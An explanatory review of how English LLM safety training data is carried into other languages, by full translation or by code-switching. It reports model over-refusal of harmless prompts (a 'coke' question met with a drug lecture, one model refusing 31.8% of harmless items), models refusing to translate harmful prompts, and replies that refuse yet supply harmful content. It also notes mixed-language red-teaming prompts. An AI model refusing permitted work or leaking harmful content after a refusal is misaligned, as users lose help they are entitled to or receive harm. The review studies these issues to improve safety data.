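# Code-switching augmentation versus full translation of safety training data

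## What are the two ways of carrying English safety data into other languages?

In safety training, developers teach a large language model to decline harmful requests, using example requests paired with the answers it should give. Most of these examples are in English, but people use the models in dozens of languages. A developer who wants a model to decline harmful requests in Bengali or Swahili as well can commission new examples in those languages, which is slow and expensive, or adapt the English ones.

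Full translation translates the whole item into the target language. Code-switching augmentation replaces only some words or phrases with equivalents from one or more other languages, so each new item mixes languages. Linguists use "code-switching" to mean moving between languages within a conversation or a sentence. In both methods, the original item, usually in English, is called the seed prompt.

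### How English-centred the field is

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, selecting those with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract and dropping 28% as irrelevant. They found six papers on English alone and one covering any other language in 2020, compared with 118 and 35 in 2024. The difference grew from 5 papers to 83, which they describe as a widening gap. But the share of work beyond English also grew, from a seventh to a little under a quarter, so the imbalance is large but not clearly getting worse. English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language, and 50.6% of the English-only papers never name the language they studied.

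The survey leaves out the machine-learning conferences and stops in 2024, but a count of datasets also shows that English dominates. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites the systematic review *SafetyPrompts* (2024) for a figure of 113 English-only datasets out of 144, or 78.5%. The share across the survey's five years of papers is nearly the same, at 169 of 218. Of 24 top-ranked models that had a technical report, 20 offered wide language support, but Yong and colleagues found only five reports that described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages.

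This matters because refusals learned in English carry over unevenly to other languages. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Low-resource languages have little digital text, so they have little training data and weaker machine translation.

### What a safety dataset contains and what it is for

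A safety dataset is built around harmful prompts, and a training set pairs each one with a refusal. Better datasets also include harmless prompts that share vocabulary or phrasing with harmful ones but deserve an ordinary answer. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 of these, written by hand, along with 200 harmful contrasts. A Llama 2 chat model of that year responded to one of the harmless prompts, "Where can I buy a can of coke?", with a lecture about illegal drugs.

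Harmless look-alikes are included because training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model trained on harmful queries paired with refusals learns to associate refusal with the harmless wording in those queries as well as the harmful part, and then refuses other requests that contain that wording. It therefore helps to separate the harm-bearing span, the words that make a request harmful, from the wording around it. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) used this separation to build the MSafeTemp dataset in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They cut the harm-bearing phrases out of English prompts, translated the rest, and filled the gaps in the target language with either harmful or harmless phrases. This produces pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with nearly the same wording.

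Safety data can be used to test a chat model, to train it to refuse, or to train a guard model, which is a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Testing needs only prompts and a way to judge the replies. *Minionese* (2026), for example, pairs 385 harmful prompts with 385 harmless twins and covers 18 languages. Training a chat model to refuse also needs answers, while training a guard model needs a label for each text but no refusals. *CREST* (2025) machine-translated labelled data into 13 languages to train a guard model meant to cover 100. Guard models have the same English bias as chat models, according to *SEALGuard* (2025), and the same need to let harmless text through. However, a guard model's accuracy on mixed-language text is only indirect evidence of how a chat model would behave after training on such text.

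Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one of two common training methods for chat models, trains a model further on prompts paired with the desired answers. When a harmful prompt is paired with a refusal, training adjusts the model's parameters to make each word of the refusal more probable. SFT datasets normally also include ordinary questions with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals would learn to refuse everything.

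Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses two answers per prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before training, which discourages the model from drifting far from that copy. RefusEU, a dataset built by Krasnodębska and colleagues, pairs each harmful question with a refusal as the chosen answer and an unsafe reply as the rejected one. It has over 4,000 such items in each of 12 European languages. Developers can also combine methods, as Neuwinger and colleagues did by running SFT before DPO.

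### Refusal rate, attack success rate and over-refusal

Three rates measure the result. The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that a model declines to answer. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts that count as safety failures. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model declines to answer.

Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful prompts and sorts the replies:

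- 70 refuse and stop there
- 6 open with a refusal and then supply the harmful content anyway
- 14 supply it with no refusal at all
- 10 do neither, because the model misread the prompt or wrote something vague and useless

The refusal rate is 76%, since 76 replies contain a refusal. The ASR is 20%, since 20 contain harmful content. Together they make 96%, and in general

refusal rate + ASR = 100% + (replies that do both) − (replies that do neither).

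The tester then sends 100 harmless prompts and the model declines 9 of them, so over-refusal is 9%.

Studies define ASR differently. Krasnodębska et al. and Neuwinger et al. both count harmful answers. If every reply without a refusal counted as a success, the ASR for the same hundred replies would be 24%, and the ASR and refusal rate would always add up to 100%.

The gap can be big in practice. In *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) scored refusal and harm separately, using GPT-4o as the judge. On English prompts, GPT-4o had a refusal rate of 99.18% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 13.65%, so at least an eighth of its replies contained both a refusal and harmful content. On prompts mixing up to ten languages, Claude 3 Sonnet had a refusal rate of 67.03% and an ASR of only 3.18%, so at least roughly 30% of its replies were neither refusals nor harmful. These scores are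 for 2024 models and are out of date, but a model's refusal rate and ASR still need not add up to 100%.

Replies that neither refuse nor comply are a particular problem outside English. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), a judge rated how harmful the replies to adversarial prompts were. Even among replies without a refusal, Llama-3.1-8B scored 73 in English and 51 in other languages. The paper's explanation is that models follow long role-play prompts less competently in other languages. Some of the drop may come from a length limit that cut off more of the non-English replies. A low ASR on translated or mixed text can therefore mean either that the model refused or that it failed to follow the prompt.

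A low ASR can also come with over-refusal. On the translated prompts that Neuwinger and colleagues derived from the test set HarmBench, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B both had an ASR of 0.4%, but Qwen refused 3.5% of the harmless versions and GPT-OSS refused 31.8%. Both over-refusal figures are probably too high, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. But mislabeling probably doesn't explain the ninefold difference, because both models were tested on the same prompts.

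### One request in four versions

*XSTest* contrasts killing a Python process, which is a routine thing to do to a stuck computer program, with killing a person. Here is the harmless request, slightly lengthened, in four versions:

| Version | Text | What it keeps | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English seed prompt | How do I kill a Python process on my laptop? | Everything | Nothing |
| Full translation into Spanish | ¿Cómo mato un proceso de Python en mi portátil? | The meaning, if the translation is good | Every word except the name "Python", and the grammar |
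| One phrase replaced | How do I kill un proceso de Python on my laptop? | English grammar and most of the English words, including "kill" | The object of the verb |
| Several languages mixed | How do I töten un proceso de Python sur mon ordinateur portable? | The opening words and the English word order | The verb (now German), the object (Spanish) and the place (French) |

The frame is the part of a mixed sentence that stays in the original language and supplies its grammar. Linguists call the frame's language the matrix language. The frame is English in both mixed versions above, though little of it remains in the last one.

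With partial replacement, the choice of which words to replace can affect how much the model learns about the other language. This request is harmless because of the object of "kill". If the object is in Spanish, a model has to understand the Spanish phrase to tell the request from its harmful counterpart. If only "on my laptop" is in Spanish, the model can decide from the English alone, so the example may teach it little about Spanish. A full translation has no English for the model to rely on. Partial replacement is also prone to dictionary errors. For example, a dictionary may translate "kill" as "töten", but a German programmer would more likely write "beenden" (to end).

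Mixed prompts also leave open what language the answer should be in. In *OLA*, Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026) asked five models English questions containing Korean noun phrases, such as the Korean for "warm-up set" in a question about exercise, and Korean questions containing English ones. Human annotators expected replies in the question's main language. The models replied in that language only 60.9% to 85.8% of the time, although they did so almost perfectly when the prompt named the language to use. Anyone building a dataset of mixed prompts and refusals therefore has to choose a language for each refusal.

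A dataset can be multilingual without mixing languages within an item. RefusEU covers 12 languages, but each item is entirely in one language. A mixed dataset might cover only two, with both in every item. MSafeTemp prompts also normally stay in one language, because they are made by filling a translated template with phrases in the same language. Speakers can also switch languages between sentences, for instance by pasting an English paragraph and asking about it in Korean. Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026) note in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* that "code-switching" strictly means switching between sentences and "code-mixing" means mixing within a sentence, though most authors use the terms interchangeably. Despite its name, code-switching augmentation mostly produces mixing within a sentence.

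### Mixed text as something people write

One reason developers might want mixed training data is that the familiar English around a foreign phrase may help a model connect that phrase to what it has already learned. Gupta and colleagues review results in which putting target-language words into English examples improved performance on tasks such as grammar correction. Whether this works for refusals is an empirical question.

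The other reason is that people mix languages when they write. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 43% of the world's population is bilingual and another 13% trilingual, and describes mixed text as common across social media. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) gives Hindi–English and Arabic–English as everyday examples in the Global South, where safety tests still mostly target English. Yong and colleagues also want safety tests to include code-switching as real speakers use it. On this view, a model should refuse a harmful request in mixed Hindi and English, and answer a harmless one, whatever data it was trained on.

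It is less clear how often people mix languages this way with chatbots. In *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026), 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people use four languages daily, each held two short conversations with a chatbot. Between 28% and 67% of the students, depending on the topic and the model, changed language between messages at least once, but only 13 of their 479 messages contained more than one language. In one of these, a student describing career plans in Papiamentu, the local Creole, switched to Dutch for "beleid/onderwijs inspectie" (policy/education inspection). The sample is small, and the chatbot may have discouraged mixing because it opened in English and had instructions to reply entirely in the language of the student's latest message. Still, people probably mix languages less in messages to chatbots than among friends, and a dataset with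 several languages in every sentence would differ considerably from what these students typed.

### What to compare

The two methods differ in cost, in the errors they introduce, in the languages they reach and in their effect on refusal.

The cost of carrying safety data into another language includes both producing the data and checking it. Neuwinger and colleagues point out that recruiting native speakers to work on such unpleasant material is expensive and slow, and that a language model will often refuse to translate a harmful prompt. Gupta and colleagues describe swapping aligned words or phrases between languages as the cheap baseline for producing mixed-language text.

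A translation can lose the harmful meaning of a prompt, or keep it in stilted wording, known as translationese, that real users would not write. A common check is back-translation, which means translating the text back into its original language to see whether the meaning is the same. Mixed text can have errors at the points where the language changes.

The number of languages a safety dataset lists can overstate its coverage. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French. They warn that a dataset described as "14 languages, 20,000 examples" may contain, for one low-resource language, only a few hundred machine-translated prompts checked by a single person. In one pipeline that processed Hausa and Swahili identically, only the Swahili text met the makers' quality threshold.

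The effect on refusal matters most, but no published experiment appears to have compared the two methods directly, by training one copy of a chat model on a full translation of a safety dataset and another copy on a code-switched version. Any conclusion has to rely on studies that tested one method at a time, usually with different models, languages and judges.

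## How is a safety dataset translated in full, and where do errors enter?

To translate a safety dataset in full, a developer picks the seed prompts, translates them, translates the answers or generates new ones in the target language, checks that every label still fits, and asks speakers of the language to review a sample. Errors can enter at every step, and the later checks catch some kinds much better than others.

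### Choosing the seed prompts

Translating a mislabeled English prompt produces a mislabeled prompt in every target language. MultiJail, a test set of 315 supposedly harmful English prompts and their translations into nine other languages, probably contains a fair number of mislabeled prompts. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 rate how harmful each English prompt looks from its wording alone. It rated 45 of them (14.3%) as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. Some of the 45 may be correctly labeled, but each one that isn't also has nine mislabeled translations.

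Seed prompts also reflect the culture of the people who wrote them. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced XSafety, a test set in ten languages drawn mostly from a Chinese dataset. The team removed items tied to China by hand, such as a question about migrants and crime rates in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, then kept 200 items for each of 14 safety issues. The French set therefore omits these China-specific questions, but it also lacks equivalent ones about France, such as a question about migrants and crime in Marseille.

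### Translating the prompts

A developer can translate a dataset with a conventional machine translation system, which is trained on matching sentences in two languages, or with a large language model. *CREST* used both, with conventional systems for most high-resource languages and GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 for most of the rest. The typical errors in such a dataset may differ between languages simply because different systems translated them.

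Language models sometimes refuse to translate harmful prompts. Refusal training teaches them to react to harmful content, and they may do so even when the task is only to translate it. Developers may want some of these refusals, since translated weapon instructions are as usable as the originals. But each refusal leaves an item out of the translated safety dataset, and the missing items are likely to be the most explicit ones.

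A translated dataset can lose many examples if nobody tracks failed translations. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, 978 of 6,820 translations (about 14%) of chat logs and adversarial prompts failed the first automatic checks. Failures in the pilot run included refusals, malformed output and missing turns of dialogue. The researchers retranslated the failures from the English originals until only four remained.

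Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, built Hindi training data by having Llama-3.1-405B translate everything except code, web addresses, formulas and similar material. This "selective translation" differs from code-switching augmentation because the ordinary wording still ends up in Hindi. To avoid refusals, they first used a guard model to pick out the unsafe items, about 5% of the total, and sent those to Google's translation service, which translates harmful text without refusing.

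They also compared the Llama translations with a version of the data translated entirely by Google. Every model in the table below was trained on 200,000 English examples plus the Hindi data shown.

| Hindi examples | Translator | Open questions (1–5) | Math (%) | Following instructions (%) | Multi-turn chat (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000, filtered | Llama | 4.12 | 38.67 | 45.44 | 4.32 |
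| 20,000, filtered | Google | 4.02 | 36.32 | 43.77 | 4.10 |
| 100,000, filtered | Llama | 4.15 | 40.86 | 46.39 | 4.62 |
| 100,000, filtered | Google | 3.98 | 40.71 | 44.65 | 4.17 |
| 200,000, unfiltered | Llama | 4.18 | 43.44 | 43.77 | 4.43 |
| 200,000, unfiltered | Google | 4.05 | 44.50 | 46.63 | 4.55 |

With filtered data, the Llama translations scored higher on all four tests at every dataset size from 20,000 to 100,000. With the full unfiltered data, Google's scored higher on three of the four. After a further round of DPO on unfiltered data, each translator led on two. The paper overstates these results when it describes the Llama translations as consistently better. The experiment also can't show which translator is better for harmful prompts, because none of the four tests measures refusal and Google translated the unsafe items in both versions. The only practical reason to send harmful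 prompts to a conventional system is that it returns a translation.

### Five errors in translated prompts

MultiJail was presented as the work of native-speaking translators, so it should be better than raw machine output. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rate 945 of its translations from 1 to 5. The raters judged 40 poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, together about 11% of the sample.

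**Translation can make a harmful prompt harmless or meaningless.** In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming a car. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it. Answering the question about warming a car is harmless, but a tester who relies on the English prompt's label may count the answer as a safety failure.

**Slang turns formal.** The Chinese version of the car question kept more of the meaning. It asked how to start a car by connecting wires, but lost the slang and most of the suggestion of theft. Zhang and colleagues told raters to give overly formal versions of casual prompts a 3 or a 4. A developer who discards only translations rated 1 or 2 would therefore keep most of these, and the training data would contain few prompts that sound like a teenager wrote them.

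**A word is translated in the wrong sense.** A Bengali translation rendered "drugs" as "medicine", which turned a question about drug dealing into one about selling pharmaceuticals. "Toxic" could be mistranslated in the same way, because it can mean either abusive or poisonous. In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) prompted a model with a safety instruction to check whether a request contained harmful, racist or "toxic" content. They translated the instruction into each of Aya's languages with NLLB, the open translation model from *No Language Left Behind* (2022). If a translation used the word for "poisonous", the model would be told to look for chemicals instead of abuse.

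Translation produces translationese, wording that follows the source language too closely. Spanish speakers usually call a good password "segura" (secure), but a translation may call it "fuerte", copying the English "strong". The sentence is understandable and the label is still right, so a check on meaning won't catch it. Üstün and colleagues noticed translationese throughout their translated data but didn't measure how much it mattered. *Minionese* produces it on purpose by translating each prompt into the target language, back into English, and into the target language again. Translationese could be a particular problem in training if the harmful prompts are translations and native speakers wrote the harmless ones, because a model could learn to refuse whatever sounds translated.

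**Translated prompts keep the places and groups from the English originals.** For example, a Bengali prompt asks for an American politician's Social Security number, an identifier that Bangladesh doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues selected 30 prompts that had perfect translation scores but on which models' safety differed unusually sharply from English. Native speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them.

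These errors seem to distort results for individual prompts much more than averages. In Zhang and colleagues' data, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder or easier a prompt was in another language than in English, after accounting for the language's overall effect. But 6 of the 50 most extreme cases were severe mistranslations, compared with about 2 expected by chance.

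### Does replacing foreign references help?

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, built a dataset that separates the last kind of error from the others. They started with Do-Not-Answer, a set of English questions that a model should decline, and used Google Translate to translate it into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the output to produce a literal version of each prompt. They then rewrote each literal version with local references, idioms and phrasing while keeping the harmful intent, and checked one another's work.

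The researchers calculated how likely models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were to produce a standard refusal phrase. The average was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localized ones. Nearly all of the difference came from Hausa, where the figure rose from 3.57% to 3.95%. It changed by at most 0.02 percentage points in the other three languages. The calculation misses refusals in unusual wording or an unexpected language, so the true refusal rates may be higher. But with figures this close to zero, the comparison was unlikely to detect an effect of localization.

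Oppong and colleagues also measured activity inside the models. Harmful and harmless English prompts produce reliably different patterns of activity, and they checked how much of that difference appears when the prompts are in another language. In most cases it was under 10%, whether the prompts were literal or localized. In Hausa and Twi, the literal prompts preserved more of the difference than the localized ones in all three models with published figures, which suggests that literal translations may make a model look slightly safer than it would be with local users. Amharic showed the opposite pattern in one model. They trained no models on their localized prompts, so these results don't show whether such prompts make better training data.

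Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, did train on automatically localized data, though for a guard model. A language model first separated the culturally specific English items from the generic ones. Before translation, another model, Mixtral-8x22B, rewrote the specific items for each target culture, changing details such as names, places, food and festivals. For Indian readers, a request for a joke about Jews became a request for one about Sikhs. The team chose Mixtral partly because it doesn't refuse to rewrite harmful text. GPT-4o gave the rewrites an average score of 3.74 out of 5, and some were unchanged or only superficially edited. Neuwinger and colleagues also localize their template-made prompts, and require them to keep their harmful intent.

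### Translating the answers or generating new ones

Translating the English refusals is simple and keeps them consistent, but it adds a second round of translation errors, and the model learns to refuse in the unnatural phrasing of translated text.

Üstün and colleagues generated new refusals instead. They gave an early version of their own model the harmful prompts in each language, along with the translated safety instruction, and saved its answers. They then trained the final model on the prompts and these answers, leaving out the instruction. The refusals were in the right language, but human annotators found the trained model's own refusals very apologetic, repetitive and unspecific. Some generated answers may also not be refusals, since the early model gave harmful answers to about 12% of test prompts even with the safety instruction. A developer who copies this method should check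 the answers before training on them.

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid building a set of answers because they consider answers in each target language expensive and prone to translation errors. They run two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives the harmful prompt in both English and the target language, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in the target language. The student receives only the target-language prompt, and training moves its word probabilities toward the teacher's. The method still requires translated prompts, so it removes only the translation errors in the answers.

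### Checking the labels

One way to check a translation is to have a model label the English prompt and its translation separately, then compare the labels. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* did this for 1,213 prompts in 11 languages. Of the prompts the model labeled harmful in English, it labeled 6.7% harmless after translation. The rate ranged from 5.2% in Russian to 8.6% in Persian.

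Much of that disagreement probably comes from the judge's own inconsistency, because it agreed with the original dataset labels on only 88.7% of the English prompts. Its agreement on translations was at most 3.5 points lower, which roughly indicates how often translation changed the label. When the same judge saw each translation next to its original, it rated at least 99.4% of the translations in each of the four safety datasets as preserving the intent. That figure is probably too high, since a judge that has just read the English can fill in what the translation lost. The true rate of changed labels is likely between these two estimates, and it depends heavily on the prompts. Labels matched for 99.2% of the blunt requests in one dataset, but for only about 90% of the prompts in the two datasets built around borderline cases.

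CultureGuard uses Google Translate and checks labels by back-translation. An English guard model labels both the original and the back-translated version, and CultureGuard removes the item if the labels differ. The developer therefore doesn't need a good judge of Thai or Hindi, but the check can fail in both directions. As the paper acknowledges, an error in translating back into English can remove an item whose translation was fine. An error in the first translation can also go undetected. For example, if "drugs" in the sense of narcotics is translated into a Bengali word for "medicine", it might come back as "drugs", since the English word covers both. And if labels on borderline prompts change most easily, the filter will tend to remove the items that teach a model where the boundary is.

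Labels on model answers have similar problems. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), labels for the original text and its translation agreed for 83.1% of sampled answers to Swahili requests and 72.4% of sampled answers to Igbo requests. For Igbo, the judge labelled 31 answers safe in the original but harmful in translation, and 14 the other way round. Either the translations made the answers look worse or the judge missed harm in original text that it couldn't read well, and the counts alone don't show which.

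Joshi and colleagues also had a language model rate each translation for fluency, accuracy and similar qualities, with a threshold of 3.5 out of 5 so as to lose few items. (Paul and colleagues, who share several authors with them, demanded full marks on a similar rating and discarded about half of their data.) They then trained guard models on successive versions of the dataset and averaged their scores over eight tests in up to nine languages. The score is F1, which is high only if a guard model catches most harmful text and raises few false alarms:

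- 64.22 for an earlier guard model trained on English data
- 81.69 with plain translation
- 82.78 with cultural adaptation added
- 83.12 with adversarial prompts added as well
- 84.17 with quality filtering on top

Translation accounts for most of the improvement, and the later steps add about 2.5 points in total. Cultural adaptation adds 1.09 points, but about four-fifths of that gain comes from two of the eight tests, and the adapted version did slightly worse on two others. The effect of filtering is harder to interpret because the paper describes even the plain version as translated and filtered, so the last step probably compares stricter filtering with looser filtering. That step still added about as much as cultural adaptation did, while removing data. These results are all for guard models, so they are only indirect evidence about refusal.

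### Review by speakers

Most teams that use human reviewers can afford to have them check only a sample. For *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), reviewers proofread 100 random Google translations per language and agreed with about 97% of them on average. That is reassuring about the dataset as a whole, but such a small sample leaves the error rate uncertain. If 3 of the 100 translations are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%. The reviewers have also fixed only the errors they saw, so any in the unchecked translations remain.

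XSafety was checked much more thoroughly. Wang and colleagues also began with Google Translate, but then paid professional translators to proofread the output twice. The translators changed 15.5% of the text in the first round and 3.4% in the second. They were also told to adapt anything that wouldn't seem harmful in the target culture, so not every change was a correction. When the researchers then inspected a random tenth of the data, over 99% of it passed. The second round suggests that one professional pass still leaves a few percent of items in need of changes. Compared with MultiJail's 11%, XSafety's result also suggests that repeated checking matters more than whether a person or a machine wrote the first draft, although the two teams used different raters and standards.

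Reviewers tend to concentrate on test data, and Aya is an example of how this can leave the training data worse. Annotators who judged Aya's answers in English, Arabic and Hindi could flag any test prompt that Google Translate had made harmless, and they flagged none. For languages that the source datasets didn't cover, Üstün and colleagues used NLLB instead. They considered its quality questionable for some of these languages, so they used its translations only for training.

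### From a wrong label to over-refusal

A bad translation in a test set gives a wrong score on one item, but in a training set it can teach the model something false. For example, if the English original of the Bengali question about warming a car came with a refusal, and the developer translated both, the training data now pairs a harmless question with a refusal. A model trained on that pair learns to refuse the question, and probably similar questions about cars. A guard model would learn the same mistake from an "unsafe" label.

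The outcome depends on whether the model that writes the answer is given the English original. A model given only the Bengali might explain how to warm a car, and the pair would be useless as safety data but otherwise fine. In Qin and colleagues' method, the teacher is also given the English, so it would probably refuse, and the student would learn to refuse the harmless Bengali question.

Even a low error rate can matter, because safety datasets often contain many more harmful prompts than harmless ones. Suppose a developer translates *H* harmful prompts with refusals and *B* harmless ones with ordinary answers, and a share *e* of the harmful prompts turns harmless. Ignoring errors in the other direction, the share of harmless prompts in the new dataset that teach refusal is

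*eH* / (*eH* + *B*).

In a dataset of 1,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, the 8.6% rate for Persian would leave 86 of 336 harmless prompts, or 26%, paired with a refusal. Since that rate includes the judge's own errors, a more cautious estimate is 2.2%, the drop in the judge's agreement with the original labels from English to Persian. That gives 22 of 272, or 8%. Adding harmless examples lowers the share, and with 1,000 of them even the higher rate gives only 8%. How much over-refusal this would cause is uncertain, since a few dozen contradictory examples may have little effect on a model.

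Translation errors can also make a harmless prompt harmful. *No Language Left Behind* uses the term "added toxicity" for offensive content that appears in a translation but not in the source, because of a wrong word choice or an invented word. If a prompt altered in this way keeps its ordinary answer, the model learns to comply with a request it should refuse.

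## How is a code-switched safety dataset made, and what goes wrong in it?

Code-switching augmentation leaves part of each seed prompt in English, so translation can't damage that part. Whether the dataset has fewer errors than a fully translated one depends on how the developer replaces the rest. They can swap in single words from a bilingual dictionary, translate one phrase and put it back into the English sentence, or ask a language model to blend the prompt with its translations.

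### Replacing words from a dictionary

The dictionary method needs only a bilingual word list and a short program. In *CoSDA-ML* (2020), the program picks sentences at random, selects words in them, and replaces each selected word with a dictionary translation in a randomly chosen language. If the dictionary lists several translations, the program picks one at random. It makes new choices for every training batch, so the same mixture rarely appears twice.

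The developer sets how many words to replace. *Bilex Rx* (Jones, Caswell and colleagues, 2023) gave each word a 0.4 probability of being replaced when training translation models on about 200 languages. *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026) aims to switch 10% of words and uses a program that labels parts of speech to help control where the switches fall.

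Replacement words are taken from a dictionary without regard to the sentence, so they can have the wrong meaning. Jones and colleagues give the example of the English verb "fool", which can be randomly replaced with the French "sot" (a foolish person) when the sentence needs "tromper" (to deceive). In the request about killing a Python process, a Spanish dictionary could supply the verb "procesar" for the noun "process".

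Such errors multiply when a developer joins two dictionaries through English, as Iyer, Barba and colleagues (2023) point out in *Code-Switching with Word Senses for Pretraining in Neural Machine Translation*. For example, French "médicament" can become English "drug" and then Spanish "droga", which usually means a narcotic. In a safety dataset, this mistranslation would turn a question about medicine into one about illegal drugs.

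Human ratings suggest that replacing words using a dictionary can make sentences considerably harder to understand. Hamed, Habash and Vu (2023), in *Data Augmentation Techniques for Machine Translation of Code-Switched Texts*, put English words into Egyptian Arabic sentences, the reverse of the usual direction for safety data. In a sentence about a light, their dictionary method replaced the Arabic for "turn on" with "kindle", and it used "wanting" where the sentence needed "want". Three bilingual speakers rated versions of 150 sentences made by eight methods. On average, they could at least guess the meaning of 65% of the dictionary versions, compared with 91% to 96% for each of the other methods.

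One of those other methods also replaced words at random places, but it took the English from an existing translation of the same sentence. So looking words up without context seems to cause most of the damage, rather than mixing the languages. The better method only works if somebody has already translated the whole sentence.

Iyer and colleagues tried to repair the dictionary method. Their system identifies the sense of a word in its sentence, looks up a translation of that sense, and restores the inflection where it can. "Looking" becomes "look", then "mirar", then "mirando", which gives "The world was mirando at him". Translation models trained on this data improved. But the better of their two programs for identifying senses scored only about 79 out of 100 on English, so many wrong senses would remain.

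Jones and colleagues didn't try to prevent wrong word senses, because they considered them acceptable noise that might even help a model learn to tell senses apart. Accepting this noise is reasonable for translation, but I expect the approach to carry over poorly to refusals.

When a translation model is trained on an input containing the mistaken word "sot", the target is still the correct original sentence or its translation, which corrects the mistake. A refusal doesn't correct it, so training on a word substituted in the wrong sense can cause over-refusal, just as training on a bad full translation can.

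Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Hamed and colleagues' translation models did worse with the dictionary versions added to their training data than without them. A follow-up paper, *The Impact of Code-switched Synthetic Data Quality is Task Dependent* (Hamed, Vu and Habash, 2025), found that the same kind of data helped speech recognition, cutting the share of wrong words in mixed sentences from 64.5% to 62.4%. More natural data was associated with better translation, but not with better speech recognition. Translation is probably the closer comparison for safety training, because refusal depends on what a request means.

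Replacing words one at a time also ignores grammar. According to the matrix language frame theory, one language must supply the sentence's grammatical frame, including small words such as articles and prepositions. Under the equivalence constraint theory, speakers switch only where the two languages have the same word order. English puts the adjective first ("Italian food") and Arabic puts the noun first ("food Italian"), so switching between the two words breaks the grammar of one of the languages.

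Following these theories doesn't guarantee natural sentences either. The software that Hamed and colleagues used sometimes broke the rules it was meant to apply, and all three raters found one sentence weird even though it obeyed the equivalence constraint.

The number of switches per word roughly measures how artificial a mixture is. "How do I kill un proceso de Python on my laptop?" has two switches in 11 words, or 0.18 per word. The mixed sentences that Hamed and colleagues took from real conversations averaged 0.22. Their dictionary versions had almost the same proportion of English words as the real sentences but 0.33 switches per word, because random replacement scatters single words where speakers often switch for a whole phrase.

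### Translating a phrase and putting it back

Translating a whole phrase gives the translation system some context. In "kill a Python process", the other words show which sense of "kill" to use, and the system can handle word order and inflection inside the phrase. Errors are then more likely where the translated phrase has to fit the surrounding English grammar, and in choosing where the phrase begins and ends. *Minionese* also uses this method, translating only the words that differ between a harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart.

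*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used the method to test whether it matters which part of a prompt is in another language. The study divided harmful English prompts into an instruction, a harm-bearing span and a frame. In the harmless example "Write a guide that explains how to kill a Python process", the instruction is "Write a guide", "kill a Python process" takes the place of the harm-bearing span, and the rest is the frame. The frame stayed in English, but the instruction and the harm-bearing span could each be in English, Chinese or Spanish, which gives nine versions of every prompt.

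Three language models marked the two spans by copying exact words from the prompt, and the researchers accepted a boundary if at least two models agreed. A rule-based program matched the models' choice of harm-bearing span only 35% of the time, and in one case it marked a harmful verb but left out the target of the action. Google's translation system then translated each span separately, and a program put the results back into the English frame.

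The dataset started with 300 harmful prompts and ended with 190. It lost 55 because the models didn't agree on both spans, and another 55 because at least one of their nine versions failed a later check. In the main check, a language model compared each version with the original and judged whether it kept the intent.

Most of the later losses are weak evidence about translation. Of the 219 versions that the judge marked as losing the intent, 207 came from 28 prompts about copyright, and 24 of those 207 were the unchanged English originals. Among the other prompts, the judge found a loss of intent in only 12 of roughly 1,800 versions. It also returned no verdict for 117 versions, which removed most of the prompts about chemical and biological harm. The low rate of lost intent is encouraging but probably an underestimate, because the judge saw the English originals and no human checked its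 verdicts.

The naturalness check was deliberately loose, removing only versions that the judge couldn't interpret as a sentence. Requiring a score of at least 3 out of 5 would have kept 95% of the prompts with both spans in one language, but only 44% of one of the mixed versions.

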